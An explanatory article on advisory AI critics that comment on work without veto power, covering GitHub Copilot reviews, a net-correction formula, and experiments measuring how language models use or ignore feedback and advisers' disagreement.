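# Advisory critics without veto power: whether they change what AI systems produce

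## What an advisory critic is and how its influence is measured

An advisory critic is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that comments on work, finished or in progress, but cannot stop or change it. The work may be a computer program, a proof, a chatbot's answer or a doctor's prescription, and its author may be another AI system or a person. Many such critics are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers add them because first attempts often contain mistakes and a second reading takes little effort. But an advisory critic can improve the result only if another person or system acts on its comments, which may be misread or never read at all.

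On GitHub, a website where programmers keep and review code, a programmer who wants to change a shared project opens a pull request, which is a proposal that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the main copy. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can act as the critic by commenting on the pull request. The programmer who decides what to do with the comments is the receiver. According to GitHub, Copilot by default leaves only a "Comment" review, which does not count toward the approvals that a project may require. Copilot is then an advisory critic, because the programmer can leave all of its comments unanswered. A binding check, by contrast, stops the output or action until someone resolves its objection. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a common one, in which project owners choose automatic tests that every change must pass, and collaborators cannot merge a change while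 any of those tests is failing.

Language models already serve as both the critic and the system whose work is reviewed, with no person in between. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, a 2026 paper, describes a committee of two models that inspects each simulation job before an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) may submit it. An advisory critic can be built from the same kind of models, but this committee's review is binding, since the subtask counts as a failure if the committee still requests revisions when the permitted retries run out.

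A critic's authority therefore depends on the rules for how its recommendations are used. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) notes that a reviewer may have the right to advise, to reject on specified grounds, or to replace a decision outright, and that the same recommendation can lead to different outcomes under these rules. Sometimes a single setting changes the critic's authority. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval of a pull request toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default, and it lets Copilot help get changes approved without giving it the power to block them.

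### Grades of advice between silence and veto

In the mildest arrangement, the critic comments only when asked. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced an arrangement of this kind for programmers in April 2026, called "the advisor strategy". A cheaper model, the executor, does the task and may consult a stronger model, the advisor. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor decides when to ask. The advisor reads the whole transcript and sends back a few hundred words of guidance, and the executor continues the task.

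When advice is given only on request, the executor has to recognize that it needs some. Anthropic found that executors consult the advisor too seldom in some fields, especially coding, and tested a short reminder for any executor that had not done so in its first turn. The reminder raised the share of tasks passed by roughly 7 percentage points with Haiku, the smallest executor, had no measurable effect with the mid-sized Sonnet, and slightly lowered the pass rate with the larger Opus. On tasks where executors normally first consulted the advisor at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn went with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had so little to read by then. Anthropic ran these tests internally on its own product, but it had no obvious reason to publish the unflattering results.

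When comments are always shown, the receiver doesn't get to decide whether to ask for them. GitHub tried this too when it made its Code Quality feature generally available in July 2026. Turning the feature on also made Copilot review every pull request aimed at a project's main copy. By August 7, GitHub had withdrawn the automatic reviews because users said adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026).

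Some advisory comments must be answered. GitHub has a setting that blocks a merge until someone has marked every comment on the pull request as resolved. The setting requires only a response, since a programmer can resolve a comment without changing any code. In August 2026, GitHub added a way for programmers to submit their reason for resolving a Copilot comment, which leaves at least some record of why they rejected advice (GitHub, 2026).

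A delay requires extra time or effort from the receiver. For example, a program might hold a flagged message for ten seconds or ask for a second confirmation before sending it. Such obstacles are usually called friction, and anyone who puts up with them can still take the action. Hospital software has a version called a soft stop, a warning that a doctor can dismiss, whereas a hard stop can be bypassed only through an exception.

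The line between advice and a veto is blurry because many binding checks are only advisory for some people. On GitHub, a reviewer with administrator rights can block a merge by requesting changes, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission for the project can dismiss the objection. Administrators are also exempt from the protection rules by default.

### Two positions on force

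One position holds that people and models ignore advice they don't have to follow when it matters most. A receiver that is confident and wrong would benefit most from a critique but is least likely to act on it, and a receiver in a hurry is not much more likely to. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, bases its recommendation *Default Branch Should Require All Conversations To Be Resolved Before Merge* on the worry that if nobody has to resolve comments, people may forget important ones or deliberately ignore them and let vulnerable code in.

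In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to teams of agents that all ran on the same model. In one design, a planner broke the problem down, an executor answered, and a reviewer commented on the answer. In the other, three peers discussed a shared draft and submitted it only when all three approved. The separate reviewer's warnings were more often right, with 86.1% pointing to a real error, compared with 64.4% in the peer group. Yet when a warning was right, the team with the separate reviewer changed its next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the peer group. The peer group also solved more problems, 89.2% against 85.2%.

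The unanimity rule may not explain that result, because the peers also saw one another's drafts, talked more, and generated about 50% more text. When Yang and colleagues changed one thing at a time within the reviewer design, requiring acknowledgment of each critique lowered final accuracy. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context helped somewhat but did not close the gap. At least in this setting, where the critique appeared mattered more than whether it required a reply.

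The other position holds that a receiver free to reject bad advice does better than one that must obey. Critics make mistakes too, and a complaint about correct work does no harm unless someone acts on it. The receiver may also know things about the task that the critic does not.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, provides the clearest case. One model answered 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then checked the same answers, and after each rejection the model had one chance to revise its answer or keep it. A second copy of the same model caught 85% of the wrong answers but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. The answering model kept 15 of those 18 and changed the other three to wrong answers. It finished with 58 right, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If all 18 false rejections had led to wrong answers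 and the repairs had stayed the same, the total would have been 43, below the 52 it got without review. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors (56%) but raised the total to 64. It rejected only one right answer, so the model's freedom to refuse hardly mattered.

Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot, and it includes only 18 rejections. Still, it shows what each position depends on. Forcing the receiver to follow critiques makes sense if the critic judges the work better than the receiver judges the critique. The argument for letting the receiver refuse depends on whether it can tell valid critiques from false alarms and mostly refuses the false alarms. Which condition holds depends on how accurate the critic and receiver are, which varies by setting.

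### Why uptake does not show influence

The obvious measure of an advisory critic's influence is uptake, the share of critiques after which the receiver changes the work as advised. Uptake is easy to count but can mislead in two ways.

First, the receiver might have made the change anyway. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model solved 56.8% of the problems in a single attempt. When it could retry and was told of each failure, it solved 78.8% without a reviewer. The team with a planner and reviewer solved 85.2%. Someone who compared the team only with the single attempt would credit teamwork and review with a gain of 28 percentage points, but the model gained 22 of those without either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) calculates a similar baseline for four-choice questions. A model that learns only that its answer is wrong and guesses among the other three will be right a third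 of the time, so a critic's explanations deserve credit only if the model does better than that.

The same problem arises when people take advice from AI. If a person was already going to choose option B and the AI recommends it, their agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which a person's first decision differs from the advice and one of the two is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched after seeing its advice, but neither figure shows whether the advice was good.

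Uptake can also mislead because the receiver may follow false alarms. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models that criticised and revised their own answers to questions in materials science. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Of the worsened answers, 69.6% had been right until the model found a problem that did not exist. Judged only by the number of changes, the models would have seemed very responsive. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports the same mismatch on two sets of mathematics problems, where some methods with high rates of self-correction ended with lower accuracy than methods that revised more selectively.

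### Net correction

A better measure counts repairs and damage separately and takes the difference. Two properties of the critic enter into it. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags; the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake. Each then needs its own uptake figure:

net correction = (wrong outputs × recall × uptake of valid critiques) − (right outputs × false-alarm rate × uptake of false alarms)

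Suppose that following a valid critique always repairs a fault and following a false alarm always creates one. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a critic with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% produces 120 valid critiques and 80 false alarms, so its precision (the share of its critiques that are valid) is 60%. A receiver that follows half of the valid critiques and a fifth of the false alarms repairs 60 outputs and breaks 16, a net gain of 44. A receiver that must follow every critique repairs 120 and breaks 80, a net gain of 40.

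The free receiver wins, but only just, and small changes in uptake reverse the result.

| Uptake of valid critiques | Uptake of false alarms | Repaired | Broken | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (obedience) | 100% (obedience) | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 108 | 16 | 92 |
| 50% | 20% | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| 50% | 25% | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 40% | 20% | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 40 | 20 |

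Each valid critique that the receiver rejects forgoes a repair, and each false alarm it rejects avoids a breakage. A receiver that is free to refuse therefore does better than an obedient one exactly when it rejects more false alarms than valid critiques, in number rather than percentage. In the original example, it rejects 64 false alarms and 60 valid critiques, so it leads the obedient receiver by four. If uptake of false alarms stays at 20%, the obedient receiver does better once uptake of valid critiques drops below about 47%. A receiver that follows both kinds equally often, as in the table's last row, always does worse than an obedient one in this example, because it doesn't distinguish between them and so rejects more valid critiques than false alarms.

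The balance also depends on the critic's quality. If the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%, the critic raises only 16 false alarms. Always obeying the critic then yields a net gain of 104, while a receiver that accepts 50% of valid objections and 20% of false alarms gains about 57. This is a good argument for making the check binding when the critic is very precise.

A high share of right outputs pushes the other way. With the original critic and only 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, there are 30 valid critiques and 95 false alarms. Obedience now costs a net 65 outputs, and even the free receiver loses 4. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general condition. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right at the start, *c* the share of wrong outputs that become right, and *γ* the share of right outputs that become wrong. The extra step pays only if

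*c* > *γ* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The multiplier *p* / (1 − *p*) is 3 when 75% of outputs are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a critic that spoils more than about one in nineteen right outputs lowers overall accuracy, even if it leads to the repair of every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A critic that improved an earlier model's outputs may therefore make a more accurate model's outputs worse.

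The assumption that valid critiques lead to repairs is optimistic. In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewer from another model family prompted changes to 24 wrong answers, and only 12 of the new answers were right. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds, across several models and tests, that when a model flagged an error in earlier work and wrote an alternative, the alternative was wrong more than half the time in every group with enough cases to judge. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) accounts for failed repairs by multiplying recall by a repair rate, and it multiplies the false-alarm rate by the chance that a needless revision breaks something. If only half of the valid critiques that receivers follow produce a repair, the free receiver in the worked example gains 14 and the obedient one loses 20. The example also assumes that following a false alarm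 always breaks a correct answer. Tanveer's results give no reason to relax that assumption, since all three such revisions broke the answer, but three cases are weak evidence. Poor repair therefore strengthens the case for letting receivers reject critiques, provided they still refuse most false alarms.

### Study designs and what they can miss

Measuring net correction requires finding out what would have happened without the critic. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without the critic, then compare the finished work. Changes that receivers would have made anyway occur in both groups and cancel out. But a trial that compares only average quality measures only the net effect, so a critic that repairs 60 outputs and breaks 60 looks the same as one that nobody read. A trial that counts revisions without grading them can show that the critic changed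 the work, but not whether the work got better. Receivers in the group without the critic may also pick up its advice from colleagues, which hides part of the effect.

Machines allow a closer comparison because researchers can run the same task with and without the critic. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) counted a task as a recovery if it failed without the critic and succeeded with it, and as a disruption if the reverse happened. If *r* is the share of failing tasks that recover and *d* is the share of succeeding tasks that the critic disrupts, intervention helps only when the failure rate without the critic exceeds *d* / (*r* + *d*). Their critic was very good at predicting failure, scoring 0.94 on a standard measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfection. It still lowered one agent's success on a question-answering test by about 26 percentage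 points, which an evaluation of the critic alone would not have shown.

The design's weakness is that an agent rarely does the same thing twice. Some tasks will change from failure to success when rerun without a critic, so some of the recoveries and disruptions are noise. Vasudev and colleagues averaged over two or three runs for that reason. Tanveer removed some of the noise by giving every reviewer the same first answers, but his comparison without review allowed no second attempt, so some of the repairs may be due more to the extra attempt than to the critique. The design hardly works with people, because they remember tasks they have already done.

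Studies of people usually use a before-and-after comparison, in which the receiver decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. The method yields both uptake figures directly, as long as the researchers record each case. Totals are not enough, because very different critics can produce the same totals. Reitich shows this with published results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly before reviewing its own work and 183 afterwards. The review could have spoiled eight correct answers and fixed none, or spoiled seventeen and fixed all nine wrong ones.

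Even with complete records, not every change can be attributed to the advice, because some people would have changed their minds if asked again without it. Asking for a first decision may also alter the second, if people defend an answer once they have committed to it. Twenty of the 22 experiments relied on laypeople, who may weigh advice quite differently from a programmer or a doctor at work. When a critic comments while the work is still under way, there may be no first version to compare with the last.

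## Models given near-perfect feedback on wrong answers

When a critique fails to improve an answer, either the critique was poor or the receiver used it poorly, and most experiments don't separate these causes. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the second by giving the critic the answer key.

One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer doesn't match the key, a second model explains the mistake without revealing the correct answer. This second model has access to the correct answer, the solver's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again with all of its earlier answers and their critiques in its prompt. The loop ends when the solver gets the question right or after ten rounds.

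This critic comments on every wrong answer and never on a right one, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next. If a question is still unsolved at the end, either the critic's explanations were faulty or the solver didn't use good ones to reach the right answer.

The researchers used nine sets of questions with definite answers:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- factual trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA)
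- multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro)
- graduate-level science (GPQA)
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, once in ordinary decimals and once in base 16, which models have rarely practised

The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models (Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. There were three kinds of feedback: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, a critique that the solver itself wrote with access to the answer key, and such a critique from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A filter blanked out the correct answer wherever it appeared in a critique.

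### Accuracy over ten rounds

With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, accuracy typically rose quickly for the first two to four rounds and then slowed sharply. It levelled off below the ceiling, which is the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by making full use of the feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is roughly five to seven problems. Jiang and colleagues give no formula for the ceiling, but they set it lower where the feedback was unreliable.

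Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at decimal multiplication. In base 16, no model exceeded 20% accuracy, even though the feedback there left the intermediate products visible and hid only the final sum.

The explanations clearly helped. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than with the bare statement. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA from the better critiques, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6. Such gains aren't guaranteed when the critic lacks the answer key. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a test in which the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation to replace a generic warning. One agent did slightly better than with the generic warning, but no better than with no critic, and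 another did substantially worse.

Feedback also helped the solver answer many questions it could rarely answer alone. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and picked out those it got right in fewer than about one try in ten. Over the rounds of feedback, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 81.0% on the 58 such GPQA questions and from 4.1% to 75.4% on 122 trivia questions. Since the feedback usually worked, "friction" is a fair word for the solver's resistance to it.

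Some of the GPQA gain, however, does not require the feedback to explain why an answer is wrong. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick still reached only about 86% after ten rounds of feedback. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options even after being told repeatedly that these were wrong.

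### One problem from first answer to last

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a point picked at random inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any of the four corners.

Scout first answered 1/4, assuming that the points closer to O form a rectangle with sides half as long as the original's. The critique correctly identified the mistake. The boundary between points closer to O and points closer to a given corner is the perpendicular bisector of the line joining O to that corner. This bisector generally runs at a slant, so the region is not the rectangle Scout assumed.

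The rectangle divides into four equal quarters, each with O at one corner and a corner of the original rectangle opposite. In each quarter, the bisector passes through the center, and any line through the center of a rectangle cuts it in half. Half of each quarter is therefore closer to O, so the answer is 1/2.

The researchers asked Scout whether it had changed its understanding of the problem. It answered yes and accurately restated the point about slanted bisectors. Its second attempt, the last one printed, repeated the critique's wording about the bisectors, but then described the region as a square whose side is half the rectangle's shorter side and again gave 1/4 as the answer. That answer doesn't follow from the description unless the rectangle is a square.

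This was typical. Across models and tasks, the solvers said in more than 95% of their replies that they understood the feedback, and in more than 96% that they would update their view. An acknowledgment is therefore poor evidence that the receiver will use the feedback, which may be one reason why requiring acknowledgments didn't help in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Why errors persisted

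The researchers had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, sort the two Claude solvers' remaining failures by what had gone wrong. Two people independently labelled 50 sampled errors from each task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time. The table gives the share of unsolved problems in each group.

| Task | Solver | Feedback not used | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
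| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Unused feedback is the largest category of failures on every task, but the 100% figures are less impressive than they look because they come from tasks with few failures left to classify. The split of 85.7% and 14.3% on GPQA, for example, would fit just seven failures, split six to one. On the two larger sets, a quarter or more of the failures came from faulty feedback, even though the critic had the answer key. On one contract-law question about fire insurance, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly steered the solver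 away from the right legal theory.

"Not used" also covers both solvers that disregard a correction and solvers that accept it but are unable to carry it out. The instructions to o4-mini included a separate label for problems beyond the solver's ability, but the published results have no such group, and "other" is nearly empty. In the base-16 task, for example, a solver that fails may have ignored the intermediate products, or it may be unable to add in base 16. Testing the addition separately would have shown which. Trivia questions pose a different difficulty, because the missing fact is often the answer itself, which the critic is not allowed to reveal.

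The answer key can also be wrong. In another printed example, Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini told it to look for the cereal that had really come first, without naming one, and Scout answered wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to a valid correction. But histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico in the 1940s, so Scout's answer was probably correct. One example can't show how common such cases are, but it means that the share of "unused" feedback in the table probably somewhat overstates how often valid critiques went unused.

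### Remedies

The researchers tried two ways to get the solvers to change their answers, using Scout and Maverick on four of the tasks. The first was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. It started at 0 and rose by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but the new ones were often wrong too, and accuracy hardly improved.

The second remedy kept the rising temperature and added a ban on earlier wrong answers. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, and a program threw out any that the solver had given in earlier rounds and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, the program picked from the original 25. This raised accuracy on all four tasks by varying amounts, but every task still ended below its ceiling. The researchers plot the gains without giving exact numbers.

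GPQA questions have four options, so the ban should rule out the three wrong ones within ten rounds. The solver can fail only if the right option is missing from all 25 answers once the others have been banned, and stays missing in later rounds. For some questions, then, the solver almost never produced the right answer after reading the critiques, and no rule for choosing among its answers could have helped.

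### Causes

The one factor that tracked the failures was the solver's confidence. Jiang and colleagues measured it with semantic entropy, which shows how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. They drew 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and computed

*H* = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the estimated probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. They then compared *H* with the share of initial errors that feedback repaired. This share was close to zero where the solver was most consistent and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 where it varied most.

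That fits the worry that confident receivers are the least likely to act on a critique, but the finding is partly circular. The 50 answers came after the solver had seen the feedback, and a solver that still sticks to a wrong answer then will have low entropy almost by definition. The researchers also tried a measure taken before any feedback, the average probability that the model gave to the words of its first answer. It was a good predictor of whether that answer was right but a poor predictor of how much feedback would help.

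They could not confirm several other explanations:

- *Familiar topics.* Llama 3.3 might hold on harder to facts it had often met in training. Using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for familiarity, the researchers found no consistent pattern.
- *Long reasoning.* Scout started lower on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit (0.9% right against 2.2%) but improved more with feedback.
- *Stubborn questions.* If some questions defeated every solver, the three Llama models should have failed on the same ones. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 6.9%. For five-digit multiplication the figure was 0.7%, and it was highest on AIME, at 35.7%.
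- *Layout.* Presenting the history as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference.

Some of what looks like resistance to feedback could be copying, which these tests do not rule out. A later paper, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), examines six small models that operate software tools by writing commands. After a failed command and its error message appeared in the transcript, all six became more likely to write the same command again. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, and the content of the error message had little influence. Jiang and colleagues' solvers were also shown every earlier wrong answer, in both layouts. Rerunning their tests with the critiques but without the earlier answers would help to show how much of the apparent resistance is copying.

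### Self-correction and newer models

Jiang and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that cast doubt on whether models can correct their reasoning without outside feedback. In one example, GPT-4 scored lower after reviewing its own mathematics answers. *RefineBench* (2025) compares revision with and without feedback on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models did not improve significantly over five turns of revising alone, but most improved a great deal when they received feedback on what was missing.

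How much feedback helps depends on the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a large model fixed 89% of the issues users had raised when it was shown their feedback and 70% when it wasn't. A small model fixed 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. Most of the large model's repairs therefore needed only a second attempt, while about half of the small model's repairs depended on the feedback.

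All of the solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from 2025 or earlier, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have replicated it on models released in 2026. Two studies come close. In one, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a very similar teacher-student setup with GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. On four sets of hard problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, GPT-5 generally gained more from the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model left many problems unsolved after several turns.

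Klissarov and colleagues then trained models on such exchanges, rewarding the student only if it eventually reached the right answer. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test with feedback, whereas ordinary training on single answers helped only slightly. The untrained models had tended to repeat their first answers. At least part of the friction is therefore a habit that training can change. But every critique in the training followed a real error, so a model might learn to drop any answer that is criticized. Some models already tend to do this. One model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gave up 22–32% of its right answers when told they were wrong and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

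The most recent study, *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It compared several independent attempts at a task with the same number of attempts in sequence, where the model received feedback after each failure. This separates the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again. On 28 tasks that required specialist reasoning, models solved at most about 14% in five independent attempts, while Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts with feedback.

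So a newer model can improve a lot with critiques and still leave half the tasks unsolved. It is unclear how much of the remainder is due to friction, because the critics on these tasks differed from one model to the next and nobody sorted the failures as o4-mini did. But Yen and colleagues did see some models resubmit the same attempt unchanged. They also saw revisions that addressed every point in the feedback but failed because they broke something that had been correct. *Feedback Friction* could not detect this kind of damage because each of its questions had a single right answer.

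Models that otherwise looked alike also differed widely in how well they used feedback. On one set of programming tasks, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts and 51.7 points apart after five attempts with feedback. On a test of following complicated instructions, feedback instead narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. A developer who chooses a model by its accuracy without feedback may therefore choose one that uses a critic's feedback poorly.

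### Would a binding check have helped?

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the solver had no incentive to keep its first answer, such as a deadline or a reputation to protect, and its responses usually indicated that it would change its answer. It still failed to use some valid critiques. Wrong answer keys and corrections that the solver could not carry out may explain some failures, but cases like the rectangle problem are hard to explain unless the solver left a valid critique unused. An advisory critic can therefore fail even when its aims do not conflict with the receiver's.

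The experiment already included much of what veto power would add. The loop never accepted a wrong answer before the rounds ran out, and the ban on earlier answers also kept the model from repeating rejected ones. Both measures left some problems unsolved. A binding check at the end would have blocked Maverick's eight remaining wrong answers on AIME but would not have corrected them.

The case for a binding check here depends on how much worse a wrong output is than none, which *Feedback Friction* did not measure. A missing prescription may do less harm than a wrong one because someone will notice that it is missing, but a blank on an examination usually scores no better than a mistake.

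The result also depends on the critic's accuracy, which the experiment guaranteed. If the critic had wrongly rejected correct answers, the ban on rejected answers would have ruled those out too. Real critics have to work without an answer key, since a solver would be unnecessary if the correct answers were already known.

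## Models contradicted by an adviser of known accuracy

When a critic may be wrong, a model must weigh its confidence in its own answer against the critic's reliability. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how models do this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and a peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

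In the main task, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the answer of another language model, the adviser, together with the adviser's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The researchers varied this prompt in three ways:

- The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx".
- Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%.
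- The model's own first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".

The adviser was fictional, and the researchers set its answer to match or oppose the model's. The model was right about three times in four, so the adviser was right only about a quarter of the time when it disagreed, whatever accuracy was stated in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to advice, but not whether advice improves their answers.

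The researchers measured confidence by reading off the probabilities that the model gave to "a" and "b" when it had to choose. They rescaled these to roughly match how often the model was right on 40,000 other questions. Unlike a person, a language model has no memory of a choice beyond the text in its prompt, so blanking out the first answer removed all trace of it for the model, while the researchers kept their record. Asking the model how sure it was would have measured something else, since Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the probabilities track correctness, whereas stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

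### The ideal response to advice

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a rational receiver should end up with. If *p* is its confidence in its first answer and *r* is the adviser's accuracy, then its confidence in that answer should become

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*] if the adviser disagrees, and

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)] if the adviser agrees.

If a model is 70% sure of its answer and an adviser that is 80% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%, and it should switch answers. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. The fall is 33 points and the rise is 20, so a model that reacts more strongly to disagreement than to agreement is not necessarily biased.

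The formula also implies that a model should switch its answer if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence, so an adviser that is right half the time should have no effect.

All this assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The prompt gave some reason to doubt that by describing the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset. If the two share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the formula implies.

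### The pull of a visible answer

The table shows how often each model changed its answer after the adviser disagreed, averaged over all the stated accuracies. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models, shown here in two sizes (12B and 27B), and o1-preview was an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
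| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Three of the four models changed their first answers about half as often when they could see them. GPT-4o nearly always gave in to disagreement, but seeing its first answer had a clear effect when it received no advice. It changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones. Those 35.2% are not really changes of mind, since a model that cannot see its first answer just answers again, and its answers vary. This variation must also explain some of the changes in the table's middle column.

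Showing the answer also raised the model's final confidence in it, by about 20 percentage points in the Gemma models and 14 in GPT-4o, although it gave the model no new information about the city. There are no confidence figures for o1-preview because OpenAI did not give access to its probabilities.

The model might just have been copying the answer in front of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not just copying. In another test, the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, and the model was then no less likely to change a visible answer (33.2%) than a hidden one (31.3%). The researchers conclude that a model favours an answer because it is its own. That is probably right, although the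 altered prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made the model less likely to keep the answer.

Jiang and colleagues' solvers could always see their earlier answers, so the same bias may explain some of the valid feedback they left unused.

### Overreaction to disagreement

When the first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered confidence by far more than an ideal Bayesian update would. The average drop was 2.6 times the ideal for Gemma 3 12B, 3.4 times for Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 times for GPT-4o. Agreement raised confidence by only 1.1 to 1.3 times the ideal.

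A drop 2.6 times the ideal is impossible in the worked example because it would take confidence below zero, so these high average ratios must come largely from cases where the ideal drop is small. For example, a model that is 95% sure should lose only about 2 points when a 60%-accurate adviser disagrees, so a loss of 10 points would be more than four times the ideal.

The confidence at which a model switches its answer half the time is easier to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues estimated this threshold for Gemma 3 12B when an adviser disagreed with it and its first answer was hidden.

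| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Observed switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

With more accurate advisers, the model switched its answer nearly every time. It would almost certainly have switched in the worked example, where switching was correct. Its mistakes came when its confidence was justified and the adviser was mediocre. For example, it usually gave up an answer it was 75% sure of when an adviser that was right only half the time disagreed.

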